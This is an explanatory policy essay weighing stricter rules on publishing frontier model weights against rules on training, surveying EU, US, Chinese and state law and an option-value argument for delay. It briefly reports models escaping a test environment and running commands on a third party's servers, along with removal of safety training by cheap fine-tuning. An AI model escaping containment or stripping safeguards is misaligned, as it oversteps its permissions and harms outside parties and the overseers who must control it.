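# Should publishing frontier AI model weights be regulated more strictly than training them?

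## What model weights are and how a model goes from training to publication

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, able to write, program and operate other software, with capabilities at or near the highest any developer has reached. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. The developer can keep the model for its own staff, sell access through its own servers without releasing the file, or publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Governments worry that people will use frontier models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and that the models will act in ways nobody intended. A law against those dangers can regulate training or publication, and the choice depends a good deal on what a developer can still undo at each point.

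### Weights, and the cost of using them

A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. A weight is the strength of one such connection, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors. In training, the network receives a passage of text and guesses what comes next. An algorithm measures how far off the guess was and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After enough rounds, the weights hold whatever grammar, facts and programming skill the model has, none of which engineers wrote in by hand.

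Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or change it. The file is large but easy to move. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Running a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per token for every weight in use, and training takes about six because it also involves calculating how to correct each weight. Most of the difference, though, comes from the much larger number of tokens processed in training. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's earlier model K2 has a trillion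 weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, and its main training run covered 15.5 trillion tokens. That run therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion weights × 15.5 trillion tokens). An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹³, so the run used as much arithmetic as about 46 billion such answers.

Few individuals have the hardware to run K3 at home, even though each answer costs little. The model uses 104 billion weights per token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but all 2.8 trillion have to be available. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips on which these models run. A company can rent that much hardware, and everyone else can pay a company that has done so. Moonshot's launch price was $15 per million tokens of output, or 1.5 cents for the 1,000-token answer.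 Models that write out long chains of intermediate reasoning first use many more tokens, so their answers cost more.

### From a plan to a finished model

Developers settle the size of a training run before it starts. The engineers behind A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion weights, had about 75 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). That is roughly 1.8 million chip-hours, and from such a plan anyone can estimate the total arithmetic in advance:

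training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed of one chip × share of that speed actually reached

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, uses a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for a comparable chip and assumes that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 percent of it. On those figures, the A.X K1 plan comes to between 1 and 2.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or FLOP. At the analysis's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $3 million to $5.5 million. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model much higher, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

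Under a compute threshold, a law covers any model whose training uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would leave out both A.X K1 and K2. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can tell whether a model will be covered before they train it. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to ability. Moonshot estimates that K3 converts computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year earlier, so a fixed threshold would exempt more capable models each year.

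It also matters which arithmetic the law counts. People who talk about thresholds often mean the final training run, as Denain and Wu point out, and most of the money goes elsewhere. They estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data and models that never came out. (These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of the actual arithmetic is probably higher.)

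During planning, there are no weights for outsiders to obtain, and a developer that cancels loses only its preparations. Both change during pretraining, the long first stage of training, when the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. For leading models, this stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. The weights sit in a data center the developer owns or rents, and normally only its own engineers have access. They can stop the run, return to an earlier saved copy or delete everything.

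The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine specialized "teacher" models for K3 and then combined their abilities in one model. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated practice computers in which the model could act, during training and evaluation. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. As before, only the developer's staff have access to the model, and they can discard a bad result and go back to the base model.

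Post-training can be cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, drew wide attention in January 2025 with its model R1, whose reinforcement-learning stage took about $294,000 of computing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) takes this figure from a peer-reviewed account. Anyone who has a model's weights can do similar further training, called fine-tuning, to teach the model legal drafting or a neglected language, or to stop it from refusing requests. They pay only for the fine-tuning, because the developer has already paid for the expensive pretraining.

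Testing and use both overlap with post-training. Before launch, an early version of K3 did most of the Moonshot team's work on optimizing kernels, the small programs that control how chips carry out a model's calculations. At this stage, only employees and invited outside testers use the model, and Bengio and colleagues note that others know little about models in internal use. The developer can still retrain the model, switch it off or erase it, but cannot undo what it has already done to other people's computers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and run commands on the production servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

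### Two meanings of "release"

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two stages. On July 16, the release date given by the legal commentator Kristian Stout (2026) in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, it opened the model to the public through its website, its apps and an interface for other companies' software, and promised the weights for later in the month. It released the weights on July 27, according to Willison. "Release" commonly covers both events, and Bengio and colleagues also use it that way. But the two events differ so much in what a developer can take back that a rule for one may make no sense for the other. The dispute over whether release or training needs the stricter rule is about publishing weights.

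With hosted access, anyone with an account can use the model, but nobody outside the developer receives the file. The developer sees the requests and can refuse them, close accounts, install a better filter for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Moonshot used some of this control within days, when it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

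A developer can cut off a user's access to a model but cannot take back the answers the model has already given. Another developer can train its own model on those answers and so copy part of the first model's ability, a process called distillation. According to Stout, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

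A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its remaining control over the model. When K3's weights appeared, seven companies were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. A month later, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) described in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, had rebuilt parts of its software so that customers could fine-tune the whole model. Although they were selling the service, their account shows how soon a capable outside team could alter a model of this size.

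Bengio and colleagues state that once weights are public, no one can recall all the copies. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but someone determined will find a copy that another person has kept. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and the filters that run beside a hosted model remain on the developer's servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said publicly that a developer can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards after publication. The same article reports that supporters of open weights agree on these facts but see them as the main advantage, since no single company then decides who may use the model.

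The developer still keeps a legal claim. K3's license requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company's group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. That requirement may bind a large cloud provider, but it will not deter a criminal.

### The dispute of July 2026

These distinctions had been familiar to specialists for years, but became urgent when Moonshot's open-weight model K3 came close to the best models American companies were selling. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* ranks K3 second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that models do largely on their own.

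On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that parts of the US government were again pressing for what would amount to a ban on Chinese open-weight models, as they had in 2025. One plan was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that American firms may not supply without a license. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials wary of regulation had stopped all of these efforts, but several of those officials had since left. It was never clear that listing the laboratories would have blocked access to published weights. Axios' source said it would effectively cut off American access, whereas Stout argues that a listing restricts exports to the listed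 company and does not stop an American from downloading a public file.

The administration's public position, two days later, was narrower. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale, with the help of export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The accusations concern how Moonshot built the model, and the administration was defending open-weight models in general that same week, as *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) describes. On July 23 the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that put K3 well below other frontier models in cyberattack and defense ability. Open letters followed, from industry in favor of open weights and from Anthropic in reply. *Open letters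 about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarizes them.

No ban followed. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a federal framework for testing new models, which the White House kept private, stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule limits access to the computing power used to make a model but does not restrict published weights.

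Whether the law should set stricter conditions on publishing a frontier model's weights than on training the model remains an open question, and it applies to American and European developers as much as to Chinese ones. One position is that it should, because publication reaches the whole world and nobody can reverse it. Another is that controls have to begin earlier, because a model can be dangerous, or be stolen, before its developer has decided whether to publish it. A third is that the law should have no special rules for published weights and should regulate dangerous abilities and harmful conduct, however people get access to the model.

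## Where current rules place their checks

A legal duty can begin when a developer starts training a model, when its staff start using the model, when outsiders get accounts, or when the weights go online. Most laws now in force cover models based on the amount of compute used to train them, and impose most of their duties once the developer offers the model to outsiders. Hardly any of these laws distinguish between selling access to a model and publishing its weights, although the developer gives up far more control by publishing.

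### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do damage across the European market. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 27, 2026, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also include a model below that threshold because of its performance or how widely people use it (EY, 2025).

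Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day the developer knows that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before the model is finished. An explanatory paragraph of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* prints next to the article, explains that developers plan large runs far enough ahead to know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

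Article 52 binds only a "provider", which keeps it from being a training rule. Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the market, for payment or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means offering it in the EU for the first time. The Act's recitals list programming interfaces and direct downloads among the ways of doing so, so hosted access and publication count equally.

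Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. The Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before launch, though it does require some formalities. For example, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

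Under the Act, publishing weights can reduce a developer's obligations but never adds to them. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights and a description of the architecture, under a license that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. Kimi K3's license would probably not qualify, because it requires a separate agreement for larger companies that sell access. The exemption also excludes systemic-risk models, so a developer that publishes one has the same obligations as a developer that keeps an equally large model closed.

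Lawyers disagree about what the Act requires while a model is still inside the company. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, after AI agents got out of test environments. Some lawyers argued that the Act does not cover such testing because of the research exemption.

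The plain words of the definition favor those lawyers. But Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to address risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Early notification under Article 52 would also serve little purpose if the Act did not apply to a model until launch. The readings differ most for a model the company never releases. If the exemption is as broad as the lawyers argue, such a model stays outside the Act however heavily employees use it. For a model that does go on sale later, the Commission has a better case that the provider should have managed the risks from the start. The Commission may have to take a position soon. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report on December 4, 2026, wrote that formal investigations of both companies could open that month.

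### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use much more plainly. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

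Several parts of that framework concern unreleased models. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

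SB 53 requires planning and disclosure, but it does not let California stop a training run or refuse a release. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party to use, modify or copy, so a paid account and a public download both count. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

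The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether by hosting it or by publishing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the ban was dropped. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from November 2026, it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

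Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, follows the same pattern and adds an outside check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Because the audits are yearly rather than tied to a launch, they can catch problems with a model the company hasn't released.

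The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold may exempt some of the models that people worry about most. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights at a time, would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15.5 trillion in K2's main run. It would have needed about 160 trillion to reach 10²⁶. This estimate is rough because California's total also counts reinforcement learning, but a model close to the best American ones could easily fall below 10²⁶.

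### Washington's earlier attempts

California took its threshold from a federal order that is no longer in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report current and planned training, the results of safety tests, who held the weights and how the weights were protected.

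Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report to the government. At that speed, a cluster reaches 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. At the 15 to 35 percent of peak speed that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, it takes between 33 and 77 days. The order therefore covered both the training run and the equipment capable of it, long before anyone had to decide about release. The reporting requirement gave officials no power to refuse. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

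The same order asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) for advice on published weights. One option in NTIA's July 2024 report, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, ranged from a ban on wide distribution to staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns what people do with the model. NTIA granted that restrictions might keep dangerous tools, particularly models trained on biological data, from some people. Restrictions would also make models harder for outsiders to examine and slow safety research. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

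The opposite option was to leave publication alone or actively promote it, which would have left the government poorly placed to notice new dangers. NTIA recommended a middle course in which the government would gather evidence, monitor the most capable models and develop the ability to restrict weights if the evidence later justified it. NTIA did not think the evidence in 2024 justified restrictions.

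Six months after that, in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department exempted published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a license outweighed the risks at the time. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a more practical reason, that nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of a file after publication.

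Under the rule, a developer might have needed a license to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to publish them for everyone. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, on the theory that no adversary would bother to steal them. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, before it had any effect. The rule currently restrains nobody, though lawyers describe its status differently. Wilson Sonsini (2026) treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of non-enforcement.

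### The directive of June 12, 2026

The next federal policy was formally voluntary. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyberattack and defense abilities. The order states that nothing in the part covering this framework authorizes a mandatory license for developing, publishing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as broadly continuing an approach based on voluntary testing. However, Wilson Sonsini noted that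 the disclaimer did not mention export controls, and that a model that qualified for the framework would be an obvious candidate for them.

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that power on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access them inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

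Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a copy of the letter described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's account in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) is that the alarm began with a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any workaround. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

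The legal theory was new. Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers, and customers received only answers. For years the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the software itself does not change hands. Mayer Brown counts three opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the department's website. Congress was also considering a bill to grant the power over remote access that the letter relied on. It was unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply, a question raised in an essay for the Harvard Law Review. A senior Commerce official told Congress at a hearing that the directive went through no interagency review, so other agencies had no formal chance to object (S&P Global, 2026).

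The order affected internal use as much as sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Not all of them are foreign nationals, but the order shut a good part of Anthropic's workforce out of the company's best models. A rule about who may have access can therefore interfere with development even if it doesn't mention training.

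The government loosened the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which records the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, Anthropic's promises in return included looking proactively for security problems. Fable began returning on July 1, after nearly three weeks, while Mythos at first went only to American organizations. During the same period, OpenAI gave its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's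 request.

A letter like this probably could not have worked against an open-weight developer. Export regulations generally exclude technology that is already public, and people who run the weights themselves have no account to switch off. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a license that lets anyone download and run it.

The voluntary framework followed in August. Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks. During the 30-day review, the developer is supposed to limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. These conditions govern internal use and apply only to companies that do not plan to publish their weights. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told the industry they might add open-weight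 models later. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) found that nobody had properly defined a covered model. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

### China

China requires something close to approval before a public launch but has no special rule for publishing weights. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2025, companies had filed more than 700 models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The 2023 regulation does not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Uploading weights to a foreign website therefore does not by itself require a filing, though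 most Chinese developers also run a public service at home.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not settled how to balance development and security. He disagrees with the many people who took President Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for open source and cooperation as a decision in favor of open weights. Xi asked for security and controllability in the same speech, and the 2023 regulation gives development and security equal weight. Webster infers from the continued releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not find the risk unacceptable, since they could have stopped any of the releases by legal or other means. That seems a fair inference about those models, but it shows little about when officials would step in.

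### Which act triggers which duty

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Treatment of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notification: reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or knowing the model will. Binds only those who place a model on the EU market; reach over earlier internal testing disputed | Same as hosted access; lighter paperwork for open-source models without systemic risk |
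| California SB 53 | In force | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, internal use, and any deployment | Same as hosted access |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Largely as in California | Same as hosted access |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Being a large frontier developer; incidents | No separate release rule |
| US executive order of 2023 | Rescinded | Planned or actual training above 10²⁶ operations; owning a very large cluster | No separate duty |
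| US export rule of January 2025 | Not enforced | Exporting closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Exempt |
| US directive of June 12, 2026 | Withdrawn | Foreign persons' access to two named models, including by employees | Not addressed |
| US framework of August 2026 | Voluntary, unpublished | Planned release of a leading closed model; limits on internal use during review | Exempt, under reconsideration in August |
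| China's generative AI rules | In force | Offering a service to the public in China | No separate duty |

None of these jurisdictions places a condition on publishing weights that it does not also place on hosted access. The EU and China already regulate release more strictly than training in a loose sense, because a developer has more duties once it offers a model to the public. But selling subscriptions is enough to trigger those duties, and publishing the weights sometimes triggers fewer. The EU exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork, and China requires a filing for a public service at home but not for an upload to a foreign website alone. By contrast, two US federal policies, the 2025 export rule and the 2026 framework, placed checks on closed models and exempted published ones.

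## The case for checking release more strictly than training

People who want a stricter rule for publishing weights think current law is wrong to treat it much like selling access to a model. They argue that a developer can stop a training run, which happens at one site, but nobody can take back published weights, which can reach anyone in the world. They therefore want the law to let developers train under fairly light conditions and to apply its strictest test just before the weights are published.

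The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies the risk that people lose control of very capable AI, made much of this case in a comment to NTIA for its report on published weights. MIRI thought the models of early 2024 were too weak to cause a catastrophe and accepted that open weights help outside researchers, but it worried about the precedent that publishing them would set. It argued that a developer should publish the weights of a more powerful model only when it can be confident that they will not cause significant harm, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

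Bengio and colleagues support the factual premises but don't back a policy. They state that open-weight models need the same tests as closed ones, plus others, because other people can retrain the model and remove its protections. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that people can download and run a model in countries with no frontier developers, where the regulator may never have dealt with the company that trained it.

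These sources give less support to the premise about training. MIRI observes that weights are more secure when fewer places hold them, which is a reason to worry less about a model kept in one data center. But MIRI also wants developers to understand a model's likely abilities before training it, so that the right security is ready in time, and it wants regulators to audit those developers. It would also lower compute thresholds over time, because it estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP set in March 2024 should have come down to about 6 × 10²⁴ by now. Someone can think release is the more dangerous step and still want rules for training.

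### The controls that end with publication

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls that developers have while a model runs only on their servers. They can monitor use, limit how many requests a user makes, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off access, update the safeguards and retire the model. They lose all these controls over any copy that someone downloads.

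The controls depend on one another. Suppose someone uses a hosted model to search for flaws in hospital software. Monitoring detects an unusual series of requests, a rate limit slows the person down, and an employee reviews the account and closes it. The developer then updates a filter to block similar requests from other people. If the person runs a downloaded copy instead, the developer never sees the requests and can't take any of the later steps.

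People do get around the controls on hosted models. Someone whose account is closed can open another, and Anthropic has reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MIRI concedes that it may be easier for attackers to get around a hosted model's safeguards than for developers to stop them. Publishing a model as large as Kimi K3 also leaves some oversight in place, because the companies that run it for other people can monitor their own customers. But anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can rent chips and run the model themselves, and a smaller model may need only one machine.

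Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't repair the copies that others have downloaded. This loss is especially hard to make up for because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Attackers can also study the published weights to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

Tests done before publication become less informative afterward, because they apply to one version of the model. Other people then fine-tune it, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the result. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning,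 and standard tests often missed the change.

MIRI adds that the danger can grow after publication even if the weights stay the same. New ways of prompting or fine-tuning may bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. The developer of a hosted model can respond when this happens, but published weights remain available to anyone who learns the new technique. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand is more important.

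### The value of waiting

Two economics papers explain why an irreversible choice calls for extra caution, even from someone who cares only about the average outcome. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry proved that planners make irreversible choices too often if they replace each uncertain value with its average and build whenever the total is positive. The averages leave out the chance to learn more and change course, which a planner loses by cutting down the forest.

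The same reasoning applies to weights over two periods of equal length. Publishing brings a benefit *b* in each period. With probability *p* the model is dangerous, and the published weights then also cause harm *H* in each period, where *H* is larger than *b*. Holding the weights back for the first period reveals whether the model is dangerous.

A developer that publishes at the start gets the benefit twice and runs the risk twice, so the expected value is:

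2*b* − 2*pH*

A developer that waits gets nothing in the first period, then publishes only if the model is safe:

(1 − *p*)*b*

Publishing at once is better only if the first amount is larger, which means *b*/*H* must exceed 2*p*/(1 + *p*). If the developer learned nothing by waiting, *b*/*H* would only have to exceed *p*.

Suppose *p* is 0.05 and *H* is 100. If the developer can learn nothing by waiting, it should publish whenever *b* is above 5, but if waiting one period would reveal whether publishing is harmful, *b* has to be above about 9.5 to justify publishing at once. With a benefit of 7, publishing at once has an expected value of 4 (14 minus 10), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting has an expected value of 6.65. Economists call the difference of 2.65 the quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines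 as the increase in expected benefit from being able to wait.

Under this argument, publishing can still be the better choice. With a benefit of 12, publishing at once is worth 14 and waiting is worth 11.4. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility makes an action less attractive, and that the decision-maker still weighs benefits and costs as usual.

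If the developer could recall the weights after the first period, it would publish, see whether the model was dangerous, and withdraw it if so. The benefit would again have to exceed only 5, because the developer would no longer risk the second period of harm. Irreversibility therefore accounts for the whole gap between 5 and 9.5 in this example. Hosted access is close to the case with a recall, so the argument supports a stricter rule for publishing weights than for selling hosted access.

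It also supports allowing some training. According to MIRI, nobody can reliably determine what a model will be able to do before training it, so training is one of the main ways to find out. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that arrives separately from a project and information that only the project can produce. The second kind strengthens the case for doing some of the project. Training produces that kind of information, and the developer can still delete the model afterward. This may be the best reason to treat training and release differently, though it assumes that the model does no lasting harm, and that nobody steals it, while the developer is still finding out what it can do.

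### When waiting is worth less

The calculation assumes that a developer can discover the danger without publishing, and developers can get much of the relevant information that way. Bengio and colleagues recount that before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions for harmful purposes, much as an attacker would, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI had also postponed the release, citing safety concerns, a delay that roughly corresponds to the waiting period in the example.

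Still, no company can try everything that thousands of outsiders will try over several years. If the waiting period exposes a dangerous model only half the time, then with the same numbers, the benefit must exceed about 7.3 before publishing at once is better. If only publication can reveal the danger, that threshold falls back to 5, because waiting reveals nothing. This weakens the argument for delay but doesn't make publication any safer, since the developer would learn about the danger too late to withdraw the model.

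Staged release is meant to help developers learn more about a model's risks before they publish its weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first offers hosted access to trusted partners or the public, looks for dangerous abilities, perhaps does more safety training, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. Hosted use shows what people ask for and which safeguards fail, but it reveals less about what someone could do by retraining the model.

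Staging also has to leave open the decision to publish. The British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 came out before the model's weights, but Moonshot had already promised to publish them. If the evaluation had found something alarming, the company could have acted on it only by breaking that promise, so this staging offered little of the value the economists describe.

#### If a rival will publish anyway

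Holding back a model achieves less if another developer is about to publish an equally good one, which is a realistic prospect. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK's AI Security Institute estimates leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Webster notes that the releases have continued.

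In the two-period example, an equal rival model lowers *H*, because much of the harm will happen anyway. It also lowers *b*, because people can get most of the benefit from the rival's model. If both fall by the same proportion, the stakes are smaller but the test gives the same answer. So "someone else will publish" is a reason to publish only when waiting holds back the people who would use the model well more than the people who would misuse it.

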